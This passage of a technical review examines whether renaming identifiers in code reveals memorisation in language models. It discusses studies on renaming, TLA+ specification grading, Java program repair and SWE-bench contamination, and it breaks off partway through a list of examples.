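Yang and colleagues suggest removing duplicates from the training data as a remedy, but it is less clear how much this helps. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, models trained on deduplicated data were not significantly more resistant to attempts to extract that data.

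*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that, for ordinary text, memorisation rises by roughly the same amount each time the model size, the number of duplicates or the prompt length doubles. The finding about prompts suggests why renaming might block recall. The more of the original text a model receives, the more likely it is to continue that text exactly, and renaming leaves less of the original. In `total`, every line contains at least one identifier, so renaming changes every line.

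These studies show that models store code, and that repetition and model size increase the amount. But none of them renamed anything, so they don't show that a name can retrieve the stored code. The best evidence for that is still the test by Le and colleagues, in which GPT-4o gave fewer old answers to new inputs once the names had changed.

### Recognising a familiar problem

Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, give an example that looks like problem recognition. They asked a model for the output of a Java program that calculates the number of ways to choose 2 items from 3. When the method was named `binomialCoefficient`, the model described the algorithm and justified its answer by stating that C(3,2) is 3. After they replaced the names, added dead code and complicated the order of the steps, the model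 worked through the loop with actual values and again answered 3.

The example is suggestive, but the researchers changed more than the names, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it found the answer. They also labelled a larger sample of explanations from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, using only problems it had solved with both the original and the new names. The model answered without reasoning in 16.1% of cases with the original names and in 2.7% after renaming. This fits the idea that familiar names let a model answer without reasoning, but recognition, recall and word association would all produce that pattern. Explicit signs of a shortcut based on surface cues were rarer with the original names, at 6.3% against 10.7%.

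### How much can a model infer without the names?

Renaming stops a model from recognizing a problem only if the rest of the code doesn't reveal it. Researchers can measure how much meaning remains by asking models to restore the missing names. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) did this with 51 recent Java projects in *More Context, Mixed Results*. They replaced the names of classes, methods and fields (the variables that belong to an object or class) using three obfuscators, tools that make code harder to understand. Three language models then suggested names, first from a single method and then with more of the surrounding code.

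In one case, the renamed method `g` checked whether a file could be read. Qwen restored the original name, `isReadable`, when given the surrounding class and related methods. Its suggestions of `getResource` for `getURL` and `logger` for `log` were wrong but reasonable.

The table shows the percentage of names the models restored exactly and how close their suggestions were in meaning to the originals, with an identical name scoring 100. The wider context is the whole class, the methods that directly call the target method, and the methods it calls.

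| Model | Exact, method alone | Exact, wider context | Similarity, method alone | Similarity, wider context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 5.7 | 8.4 | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 4.6 | 6.5 | 49.7 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.9 | 16.4 | 54.8 | 60.4 |

Exact matches understate how well the models interpreted the code, since `logger` is also a good name for a log. But the similarity scores overstate it. Anti-ProGuard, an older tool that restored no names exactly, still scored 44.6 on the methods where it made suggestions. The language models did better, but by less than a score of 50 or 60 seems to imply.

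Besides the code's structure, the models still had the names of external libraries and their functions. A call to `canRead` is a strong hint that a method checks whether a file is readable. Removing those names too would probably lower the scores.

Recall could have helped some of the models. OLMo's training data is public, so Queyrut and colleagues searched it and removed methods with distinctive exact matches. They removed about 190 to 250 of the roughly 58,000 methods for each obfuscator. OLMo's remaining successes are therefore more likely to be inferences, although the search could have missed near-copies. DeepSeek had the best scores, but its training data is not public and it came out after the projects did.

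So a model can often infer roughly what renamed code does, but it rarely recovers the programmer's exact words. For the renamed version of `total`, it might suggest `sum_above_10`, which doesn't mention prices. Popular contest problems should be easier to recognise than these new projects, because many people have published solutions to them.

### When familiar words change meaning

An experiment from 2023 tested whether models could set aside the usual meaning of a name. Python lets programmers reassign even its built-in functions, so a single line can swap two of them:

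```python
max, min = min, max

def cheapest(prices):
    "Return the lowest price"
    return max(prices)
```

After the first line, `max` finds the smallest value and `min` the largest, so the odd-looking last line is correct. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, added such swaps to 1,000 functions from GitHub. They then compared the probability each model gave to the original body, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it gave to a corrected body.

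Every model except the chat models always preferred the wrong version. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models generally preferred it more strongly. The CodeGen models, which had more training on code, showed no clear trend with size. When chat models were asked to choose between the two versions, Anthropic's were right 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the models relied on shallow, mostly word-based patterns instead of understanding the code. But the wrong version was the original text from a public repository, so a model that had memorised it would prefer it too. Larger models memorise more, which could also explain why they did worse. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed functions the models had never seen.

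Those models are now old, and the best later ones do much better on a similar test. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models short programs in a simple C-like language, along with formal rules for what each symbol does. The models had to work out the final values of the variables, whose names were random strings. In one version, familiar operators swapped meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. In another, unfamiliar symbols replaced the operators. The swapped operators are like misleading identifier names, and the unfamiliar symbols are like neutral ones.

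These are some of the scores, in per cent, with one of the two notations that the researchers used for the rules:

| Model | Usual meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 65 | 27 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 77 | 48 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 |

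Five of the six models lost far more accuracy when familiar symbols had swapped meanings than when the symbols were unfamiliar. They could often apply new rules to new symbols, so the old meanings of the familiar symbols must have interfered. The models probably didn't misunderstand the notation, because most of them matched rules to plain-language descriptions almost perfectly in a separate test.

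The amount of interference varies, though. With swapped meanings, QwQ-32B got 7% right using one notation for the rules and 71% using the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost no accuracy on these short programs, but on machine-generated programs that were typically almost 800 lines long, its accuracy fell from 69% with the usual meanings to 47% with unfamiliar symbols and 39% with swapped meanings. Most of the loss with swapped meanings also occurred with unfamiliar symbols, so the old meanings can explain only part of it.

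*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) used an easier task to check whether the models had failed only because they had to work through so many steps. The models had to decide whether a program would run or stop with an error and, if it would stop, name the rule it broke. Openly available coding models still did especially badly when the rules changed. The study didn't include the strongest commercial models.

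### Following a misleading cue through a model

Scores can suggest that a word affected a model's answer, but changing the model's internal state tests this more directly. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, using 45 sets of short Python functions. In each set, the name or comment matched the code in one version and contradicted it in two others. For example, the word "even" might become "odd" while the code still tested for even numbers.

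They used a method called activation patching, which works as follows:

1. The model reads the matching version and the contradictory version, and the researchers save its internal numbers at every token and layer.
2. The model reads one version again, but at one token and layer the researchers replace its numbers with those from the other version.
3. They check whether the model's preference moves towards the answer it favoured for the other version.

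If it does, the numbers at that point carried information that influenced the answer. In output prediction, most of the effect in the early layers came from the altered words or code. In the middle layers it came from a few tokens further on, and in the late layers from the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

The experiment provides causal evidence that a misleading cue can affect a model's answer. The models probably weren't recalling stored solutions, because the researchers created the functions for the experiment, although such simple code resembles plenty of public code. The cue also affected the tests the models wrote, so a false name could lead a model to write a test that expects the wrong result.

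All four models often followed the misleading cues, but that doesn't show how common the problem is in practice, because the researchers kept only examples that caused a conflict in at least one of the models. The cues included comments as well as names. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and answered directly. A reasoning model might notice the contradiction while working through the code.

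### Keeping track of variables

If neutral names make variables harder to track, renaming might make a model's internal representation of what each variable does less clear. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, looked for such a representation using eleven variable roles from research on how people understand programs. In `total`, the variable `result` is a "gatherer" because it accumulates values. Other roles include keeping the best value so far and stepping through a sequence.

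The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a variable's role from a model's internal numbers, on five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a variable with a given role above one without that role, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With neutral names, the probes still scored about 0.88, only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points lower than with the original names. The score of a classifier given only the variable's name fell from 0.60 to 0.49.

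The models' internal numbers therefore contain information about a variable's role that doesn't depend on its name. But the researchers renamed only one variable at a time, so the other names and the comments could still give clues to its role. The probes were partly responding to familiar patterns in the code. When an edit removed a variable's role, they usually scored the edited version lower, but they still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having that role.

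A probe shows a correlation, but the model may not use the information the probe finds. Vasson and colleagues tested for a causal effect by strengthening or removing the relevant signals while models wrote code. Strengthening them rarely produced the intended role. Removing them from Gemma 3 12B made the role disappear in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. When they counted only programs that passed, the results were not clearly better than those from random changes.

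Even a model that encodes a variable's role could get the output wrong. It may encode that `v2` accumulates values but fail to track that `v2` holds 12 after the second price. The probes didn't test whether models track such values.

Rong and colleagues tried to improve tracking by changing a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. A separate program first identified the code that lies on a path from the input to the output, and gave those tokens a higher relevance $p_k$. While the model wrote its answer, the method then adjusted its attention $A(k)$ to each token $k$:

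$$\tilde{A}(k) = \frac{A(k)\,(p_k + \varepsilon)^{\beta}}{\sum_j A(j)\,(p_j + \varepsilon)^{\beta}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. In `total`, the method would increase attention to the filter and the addition. It changed only about a quarter of the attention units in some of the later layers, without retraining the model.

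For Qwen2.5-7B, these were the scores when names were the only thing that changed in the code. The questions come from Java versions of two benchmarks, and the model had to say whether a statement about a program's result was true or false:

| Programs | Original names | New names | New names, adjusted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 76.5 | 40.2 | 78.3 |
| CRUXEval-X | 83.1 | 74.5 | 85.5 |

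Because this is an intervention, it shows that changing the model's attention can improve its answers. The model could also do as well as before without the original names, so it doesn't need recall triggered by those names to reach that score, though it may still have used recall in the original runs. Rong and colleagues write that the models came out before the datasets, but HumanEval came out in 2021 and Qwen2.5 in 2024.

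The experiment is weaker evidence that renaming lowered the scores by disrupting attention. The researchers did not report what the adjustment did with the original names. On CRUXEval-X, it added 11 points after renaming, and it might have added as much without renaming. On HumanEval-X, it added 38 points. The original score was only 23.5 points below 100%, so the adjustment must have fixed something that the renaming had broken. But the problem it fixed may not have been with tracking. A score of 40.2 is worse than guessing would achieve if true and false statements were equally common, and across the experiment, wrong answers were much more often malformed than right ones. The new names may have kept the model from giving a usable answer, and the adjustment may have corrected that.

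### Is the dependence on names built in?

The usual design of language models, the transformer, gives each token its own embedding. `result` and `v2` therefore start out as different numbers, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat them alike. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, designed a transformer that does guarantee this. If $x$ is an input, $M$ the model and $f$ a consistent renaming, then

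$$M(f(x)) = f(M(x))$$

Changing the names in the input changes only the names in the answer. The model makes a separate copy of the input for each name. For the line `result = result + price`, the copy for `result` would be "this = this + other", and the copy for `price` would be "other = other + this". The model processes all copies in the same way and averages them. New names can only change the order of the copies, which doesn't affect the average.

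Işık and Li tested the design on logic problems rather than code. In one experiment, they altered the training data so that names always appeared in the same order, then tested the models on problems with ordinary naming. An ordinary transformer solved only 41.6% of them, compared with 95.6% after normal training. With renaming during training, it solved 93.9%, and the new design solved 98.0%. The usual design lets a model rely on names, but how much it does so depends heavily on the training data. Işık and Li argue that more varied training data can't fully solve the problem. That is true if the goal is to guarantee that names have no effect, but in this test varied names recovered most of the lost accuracy.

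They also measured how consistent GPT-5.2 was under renaming. If $P$ is a set of renamed versions of one problem, and $U$ is the set of different answers that remain after changing the names back, then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{|U| - 1}{|P| - 1}$$

Consistency is 100% if a model always gives the same answer when the names in a problem change, and 0% if it gives a different answer each time. GPT-5.2 solved 99.7% of one type of logic problem, but its consistency was 43% with three names and 1% with five. Many of these problems have several correct solutions, so the model's answer could change and still be right. Some of the variation may also be randomness between runs.

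The new design is not ready for ordinary code. It needs more computation as the number of names grows, and the tests used at most ten names, while a program can have hundreds. It also can't invent new names, which a model needs to do when it writes code. Ignoring names would hurt performance on tasks where they provide useful information. The design also wouldn't prevent every kind of recall, since a model could still recognise a memorised program by its structure.

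## Does a lower score after renaming prove memorisation?

A lower score after renaming doesn't prove memorisation, since new names can also make a task harder or cause a marking program to reject correct answers. To separate these causes, researchers need to know or control which tasks a model has seen.

### Two ways to lose six points

Suppose a model recalls the answer to a share $r$ of the tasks and works out the others correctly with probability $e$. Its score is

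$$S = r + (1 - r)\,e$$

A model that recalls 20% of the answers and works out 70% of the rest scores $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.76$. If renaming blocks all recall and changes nothing else, the score falls to 0.70. Another model might recall nothing but find the new names harder to follow:

| What renaming changes | Recall $r$ | Working out $e$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only recall | 0.20 → 0 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 76% → 70% |
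| Only the difficulty | 0 → 0 | 0.76 → 0.70 | 76% → 70% |

Nobody could tell these two models apart from their scores.

The formula also shows why a small drop is weak evidence against memorisation. Recall only helps on tasks that the model would otherwise get wrong, so it adds $r(1-e)$ to the score. A model that has memorised half of the answers but can work out 98% of them would lose only one percentage point without recall. The near-zero drops of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on short functions are therefore weak evidence of how much those models have memorised.

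### Names that the task never mentions

*ALIAS* tests the link between renaming and memorisation using specifications written in TLA+, a language that helps engineers find design errors before building a system. A program called a model checker explores every state that a finite version of the system can reach and tests whether the required properties hold. The researchers took 111 specifications from public repositories, replaced the names with random strings, and used the model checker to confirm that the renamed versions still worked.

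The tested models wrote their own specifications without seeing these. They worked from an English description of each system, with either the original or the new names in it. Claude Opus 4.8 got 28.3% right with the original names and 18.2% with the new ones. GPT-5's score fell from 9.2% to 7.0%.

Most of Opus's drop came from the marking. The model checker reads a configuration file that names the properties to check, and the task description often omits those names. One task describes a barrier, a point where processes wait until all of them have arrived. Its configuration file lists `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty`. A model might guess `TypeOK`, because many TLA+ authors use it. After renaming, the file lists `Octvcq` and `Bvwcdylhaazalut`, which no model could guess, so a correct specification fails.

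In 78 of the 111 tasks, the configuration file required at least one name that the description didn't mention. These are Opus's scores, in per cent, with each group's contribution to the overall drop:

| Tasks | Number | Original names | New names | Contribution in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a hidden required name | 78 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| With every required name stated | 33 | 68.5 | 61.2 | 2.2 |
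| All | 111 | 28.3 | 18.2 | 10.1 |

The score formula therefore needs another factor. If $g$ is the share of correct answers that the marking program accepts, then

$$S = g\,\bigl(r + (1 - r)\,e\bigr)$$

For the 78 tasks with hidden names, renaming reduced $g$ to zero, so their scores carry no information about changes in $r$ or $e$.

Two further checks support this explanation. On 77 tasks, the researchers also tried meaningful new names. Opus scored 20.0% with those and 19.7% with random strings, so the drop did not come from the names being random. They also gave Opus the first part of each published file and asked it to continue the text exactly. After renaming, its score fell 8.7 points on the 46 tasks where it had reproduced a run of at least 50 tokens, and 11.1 points on the others. If lost recall had caused the drop, the first group should have fallen more. This is a crude test of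 memory, since TLA+ files share a lot of standard text and Opus also produced such runs for 25 of the renamed copies, which existed nowhere online.

### Marking the behaviour instead

The researchers then marked the same answers by behaviour. Their program matches the variables in the model's specification with those in the original, whatever their names. It then checks that the original allows every behaviour the model's version allows, and vice versa. Without the second check, a specification of a system that never changes state could pass.

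This method worked for 90 of the tasks. It accepted all 90 renamed originals and rejected all 105 deliberately altered specifications. On those 90 tasks, Opus's results were:

| Marking | Original names | New names | Drop in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 31.8 | 21.3 | 10.4 | 4.7 to 16.9 |
| By behaviour | 38.4 | 35.3 | 3.1 | −0.9 to 7.3 |

About seven points of the ten-point drop after renaming came from the marking. In the barrier task, all five of Opus's answers with the new names failed when marked by name but passed when marked by behaviour. The remaining drop might be anywhere from zero to seven points.

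GPT-5's drop shrank from 2.4 points to 0.0, with an interval from −3.6 to 3.3. This is weak evidence that names don't affect its performance, because it solved only 10.9% of the tasks under either set of names, which left little room for a drop.

Marking by behaviour is also sometimes wrong. For example, it rejects a specification that uses true and false where the original uses 1 and 0. If every answer that passed only by name also counted as correct, Opus's drop would be 5.1 points. But that is too generous, because marking by name accepts some wrong answers. A model could pass the check by defining `TypeOK` as always true.

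### Training a model on half of the tasks

Marking answers by behaviour removes one cause of the drop, but the rest could still come from lost recall, the difficulty of unfamiliar names, or both. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows which specifications Opus and GPT-5 trained on, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they controlled which specifications a model had seen.

The researchers split the test tasks at random into two halves and trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, an open model, on each half. Both copies also trained on 292 other tasks. Each test task was then familiar to one copy and new to the other, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. They did the same with Gemma 4 31B.

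If renaming only made the tasks harder, both copies should lose about the same amount. Any extra loss on the tasks that a copy had trained on is a sign of lost memory. The researchers measured this with a difference in differences:

$$\text{DiD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\Bigl[(o_s - m_s)_{\text{seen}} - (o_s - m_s)_{\text{unseen}}\Bigr]$$

Here $o_s$ is the score on task $s$ with the original names, $m_s$ is the score with the new ones, and $n$ is the number of tasks. The results, marked by behaviour, are in percentage points with 95% intervals in brackets:

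| Measure | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming drop on unseen tasks | 4.9 (2.0 to 8.4) | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9) |
| Extra drop on seen tasks (DiD) | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |
| Total drop on seen tasks | 8.2 | 4.9 |

Qwen lost 8.2 points on seen tasks, but it would have lost 4.9 of those even without the extra training on them. A researcher who attributed the whole drop to that training would have overestimated its effect, which was 3.3 points, by more than double. The size of a drop also doesn't show whether a model had trained on the tasks, since the table gives 4.9 points both for Qwen on tasks it had not trained on and for Gemma on tasks it had.

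With scores for both seen and unseen tasks, the two unknowns in the original formula become measurable. Gemma solved 14.0% of unseen tasks with the original names, so $e$ is 0.140 if it recalled none of them. It solved 22.0% of the seen ones, which gives

$$r = \frac{0.220 - 0.140}{1 - 0.140} \approx 0.09$$

With the new names, the scores were 12.7% and 17.1%, so $e$ was 0.127 and $r$ about 0.05. On this reading, renaming roughly halved Gemma's recall and slightly reduced its ability to work out an answer. But the formula treats recall as all or nothing, and a half-remembered specification could help a model work out the rest.

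### How firm are these estimates?

These scores are suggestive evidence of lost memory at best. Both intervals for the extra drop include zero. The similar estimates for Qwen and Gemma are mildly reassuring, but they come from the same 90 tasks and from one training run per copy.

The training was also light, with each copy trained on each task only three times. It used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small set of added numbers. Full training on the same text could produce stronger memorisation.

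These specifications would normally appear in a model's training data as files in a public repository, without the test's description beside them. When the researchers trained another pair of Qwen copies on the files alone, the gain from training was only 2.7 points, with an interval that includes zero. The drop on unseen tasks was 0.4 points instead of 4.9. So either the drop caused by unfamiliar names varied a lot between training runs that started from the same model, or the test was too small to measure it well.

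Part of the 4.9-point drop on unseen tasks could still be due to lost recall. "Unseen" here means only that a task was missing from the extra training. The specifications were public, so some of them could have been in the original training data for Qwen and Gemma. The researchers' claim that memory plays no part in the drop is therefore too strong. Renaming specifications written after both models were released would give a cleaner estimate.

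Cut-off answers seem unlikely to explain the drop in score after renaming. Random names take up more tokens, and Qwen's answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so renaming cut off slightly more of them. But on the 43 tasks where no answer was cut off, the drop on unseen tasks was even larger, at 9.8 points.

### Renaming weakens memory without erasing it

Pass rates are a rough measure of memory when a model solves only a fifth of the tasks, so the researchers also measured the average log-probability each copy gave to the tokens of the original specification. With the original names, training on a task raised Qwen's average by 0.34, which in natural logarithms makes each token about 40% more probable. With the new names, the gain was 0.18, or about 20%.

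The extra training clearly left a memory of the tasks, and renaming weakened it. The copy that had trained on a task gave that task's specification a higher probability in 108 of 110 cases, and the gain shrank after renaming in all 110. Gemma's results were almost the same.

Renaming leaves the text outside the names, such as keywords and symbols, unchanged, so the results for that text are the most informative. Training raised the average for those tokens by 0.31, and renaming removed 0.07 of that gain. Since the text itself hadn't changed, the old names must have helped the model retrieve it. This is controlled evidence that names act as retrieval cues, which earlier studies mostly had to infer from scores. The effect is limited, though, because more than three quarters of the gain remained after renaming.

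The same is true of the pass rates. Training on a task added 7.6 points to Qwen's score with the original names and 4.2 with the new ones. More than half of the gain remained after renaming, so renaming does not fully remove the effect of memorisation on scores.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, found something similar with school maths problems. They trained four small models on 100 leaked problems, then tested them on the leaked wording and on paraphrases that kept the numbers and the answer. To allow for general effects of the training, they subtracted the change on 100 problems they had not leaked. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 on the paraphrases. Comparing only the two wordings would have shown a gap of 6 points and missed most of the contamination. For StableLM 2, one of the four models, the gain was larger on the paraphrases, so the gap would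 have had the wrong sign. The share of the gain that carried over to the paraphrases is uncertain, with an interval from 50% to 113%. Paraphrasing a maths problem is also not the same as renaming code, but a small gap between two versions can still coexist with a lot of memorisation.

### Seven models repairing Java

The main study on the other side of the argument is De Koning, Asgari and colleagues' *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026). They rewrote faulty Java functions without changing their behaviour and asked seven models to fix both versions. They replaced names with synonyms, such as `sum` for `add`, and changed the code's structure, for instance by turning `for` loops into `while` loops.

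They used two collections of real bugs. Defects4J dates from 2014 and is very widely used, so models have probably trained on much of it. GitBug-Java contains bugs from 2023. Each model received ten prompts for each version of a bug, and a prompt succeeded if at least one of the resulting patches passed all the tests. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Model | Bugs counted | Original code | Changed code | Change in points |
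|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3 | 72.4 | −4.9 |
| Defects4J | GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9 | 61.9 | −4.0 |
| Defects4J | GPT-4o mini | 279 | 57.2 | 51.4 | −5.8 |
| Defects4J | Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4 | 36.1 | −8.3 |
| Defects4J | Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1 | 19.1 | −16.0 |
| Defects4J | Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6 | 18.7 | −6.9 |
| Defects4J | StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9 | 6.1 | −7.8 |
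| GitBug-Java | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 68.1 | 68.4 | +0.3 |
| GitBug-Java | GPT-4o | 17 | 50.6 | 52.4 | +1.8 |
| GitBug-Java | GPT-4o mini | 15 | 55.3 | 46.7 | −8.7 |

Every model did worse on the changed version of Defects4J, but two of the three models tested on GitBug-Java did no worse on its changed version. De Koning and colleagues see this contrast, and a link to how familiar the code is, as evidence that memorised fixes inflate the scores on Defects4J.

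Some of the drop would have appeared even if the changes had no effect. The averages include only bugs that a model fixed at least once in its ten attempts on the original code. Some of those fixes were lucky, which raises the average on the original code but not on the changed code. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing any bug on each attempt, on either version. It would fix about 40% of the bugs at least once in ten attempts, and its average success on those would be 12.5%. On the changed code its success would be 5%, an apparent drop of 7.5 points. StarCoder2 went from 13.9% to 6.1%, so chance could explain almost all of its drop. The effect should be much smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fixed most of its counted bugs reliably.

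### Were the newer bugs new to the models?

The comparison between the two benchmarks depends on the models not having seen the bugs in GitBug-Java. Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus (2024) collected 199 fixes for *GitBug-Java*, made between January and October 2023, which they described as later than the training data of all notable models. That description was reasonable when they built the benchmark, but the models in the repair study are newer.

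According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so it covers the entire collection period. De Koning and colleagues put the cutoff of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about November 2023, but Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gives November 2024 for its public internet data. By then, GitBug-Java had been public for months, so Claude could have trained on the benchmark as well as the original fixes.

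Two projects, traccar and jsoup, supply 110 of GitBug-Java's 199 bugs, and both were more than ten years old in 2023. Defects4J also includes bugs from jsoup. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) found 39% to 61% of GitBug-Java's repositories in The Stack, depending on the version of The Stack. Many developers use this public collection of code for training. A model could therefore know the names and much of the code in a project without having seen a particular fix.

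That doesn't mean the models had memorised the fixes. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) looked for leaked items in 83 software engineering benchmarks and found none among GitBug-Java's 199 items. Ramos and colleagues also found that models reproduced GitBug-Java's files about as well as files from projects published in 2024, and that some models reproduced Defects4J's files much better. GitBug-Java is probably less exposed than Defects4J, but it can't serve as a set of unseen tasks.

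The samples are small too. De Koning and colleagues left out 44 of the bugs because the fix involved more than one function, and the models never solved most of the others. That left 37 bugs for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o, so a true drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed. GPT-4o mini's drop was larger than on Defects4J, but it was measured on 15 bugs.

### How much of the drop came from names?

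De Koning and colleagues applied all the suitable changes to a function together, so the table doesn't show the effect of renaming alone. They then tried to separate the effects by testing whether scores fell further on bugs that underwent more of a particular change. For Claude and GPT-4o, the change most consistently linked to a lower score was a structural one, turning a chain of `else if` conditions into nested `if` statements. Renaming by itself rarely made a difference.

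They nevertheless write in their conclusion that renaming significantly hurt Claude, probably because names act as cues for memorised solutions. Their results don't support this. Renaming appears among Claude's significant results only in combination with nested conditions, and that combination has the same effect size as nested conditions alone.

Gemma 2 is the only model for which renaming variables alone had a significant effect (p = 0.03), and that evidence is weak. Nine kinds of change give 129 possible single changes and combinations of two or three. If the researchers tested them all, about six would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and Gemma 2 has exactly six significant results.

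Renaming may have had a small effect partly because the new names were synonyms. They still described the code, so a model that relied on naming cues lost much less than it would have with placeholders or random strings. But a synonym should disrupt exact recall of a stored fix about as well as any other new name. If memorised fixes depended heavily on exact names, renaming alone should have lowered scores more.

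### Familiar code or easy bugs?

De Koning and colleagues used negative log-likelihood (NLL) to link the drops to memorisation. NLL is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to each token. Apart from the base of the logarithm, it is the same measure as the cross-entropy that Hindle and colleagues used in 2012. A low NLL means that the model predicts the file well, as one would expect if it had memorised the file.

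The measure works well in an extreme case. Ramos and colleagues found that CodeGen, a model from 2022, had an average NLL of 0.15 on Defects4J and 0.85 on new Java projects. In natural logarithms, these values correspond to typical next-token probabilities of 86% and 43%. CodeGen also completed one of Defects4J's fixed files word for word, including the comments.

De Koning and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a file's NLL and the change in a model's success. They could do this only for the four open models whose token probabilities were available. A positive correlation means that success fell more on more predictable files:

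| Model | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.22 | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.047 |

De Koning and colleagues call this correlation strong in their abstract, but even for Gemma it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in ranks. The figures also cover only the more predictable half of the files. For three of the four models, the drop grew again on the least predictable files. Lost recall doesn't explain that increase. The researchers plausibly suggest that unfamiliar code easily disrupts models' performance.

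Llama 3.1 had by far the largest drop, yet Ramos and colleagues singled out the Llama 3.1 family for its limited signs of memorisation. If memorised fixes were the main cause of the drops, Llama 3.1 should have been among the least affected.

A low NLL can also have other causes. Repetitive code is predictable even to a model that has never seen it, and it may be easier to repair. Scores on easy bugs also have further to fall, since a model that succeeds in all ten attempts can lose 100 percentage points, while one that succeeds once can lose only 10. The largest drops occurred on the bugs that models usually fixed. If predictable files tend to contain easy bugs, the correlation would appear without any memorisation. The calculation doesn't account for this, but comparing bugs with the same original success rate would help.

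De Koning and colleagues also point out that, for Gemma, the predictable files and large drops were concentrated in older projects such as Lang and Math, which have had the longest time to appear in training data. This fits memorisation, but these projects are libraries of general-purpose functions, so their code might also be more predictable and easier to fix.

Even real familiarity with a file doesn't show that a model remembers the fix. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that a fix usually changes only a few lines, so the faulty and corrected files have almost the same negative log-likelihood. The experiment with Qwen and Gemma compares the same task with and without training, so an easy task can't be mistaken for a familiar one.

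### Measurements that separate the causes

A single renaming drop can combine at least five effects, and each needs its own measurement:

| Possible cause | Measurement that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The marking program expects particular names | Mark the same answers by behaviour |
| Unfamiliar names make the task harder | Rename tasks that the model can't have seen |
| The model loses access to memorised answers | Subtract the drop on unseen tasks from the drop on equally difficult seen ones |
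| Other edits make the code harder | Change only the names |
| Lucky attempts inflate the original score | Choose the tasks using one set of attempts and calculate the scores from another |

For a commercial model with secret training data, the unseen tasks would have to be new or private, and there need to be many of them. In simulations by Opoku and Banahene, an audit detected a ten-point advantage from familiar wording only 5% of the time with 200 public and 60 private maths problems, and 58% of the time with 800 public and 200 private ones.

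Memory that survives renaming raises the scores both before and after the change, so the drop between them doesn't measure it. To detect this memory, researchers have to compare seen and unseen tasks under the new names, as in the Qwen experiment.

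## Do coding agents rely on remembered names in whole repositories?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by running commands to list folders, search for words, open and edit files, and run tests. In output prediction, the relevant code is in the prompt, but in a SWE-bench task the agent first has to find the faulty code among thousands of files, and it searches mostly by name. The tasks come from famous projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites, so a model may already know how the code is organized.

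An agent could remember the patch that the developers wrote to fix the issue. It could also remember the project's layout, for example that the code for Django's database fields is in `django/db/models/fields/`, or its vocabulary, for example that Django represents a database query as a `QuerySet`. Remembering the patch gives the agent the answer, while remembering the layout or vocabulary mainly shortens the search, as it would for an experienced Django developer.

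### Remembered patches in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had checked. One is that models reproduced parts of the tasks from memory. GPT-5, which had the developers' own fix for each task, questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the task over 15 turns, adapting its questions to draw out as much detail as possible. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

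All three models reproduced details of some tasks. OpenAI published one example for each model and no overall count, and the examples are evidence of different kinds of memory:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and a request for its text and patch. It gave the exact change to Django's username check, including the line numbers. This is clear evidence of a remembered patch.
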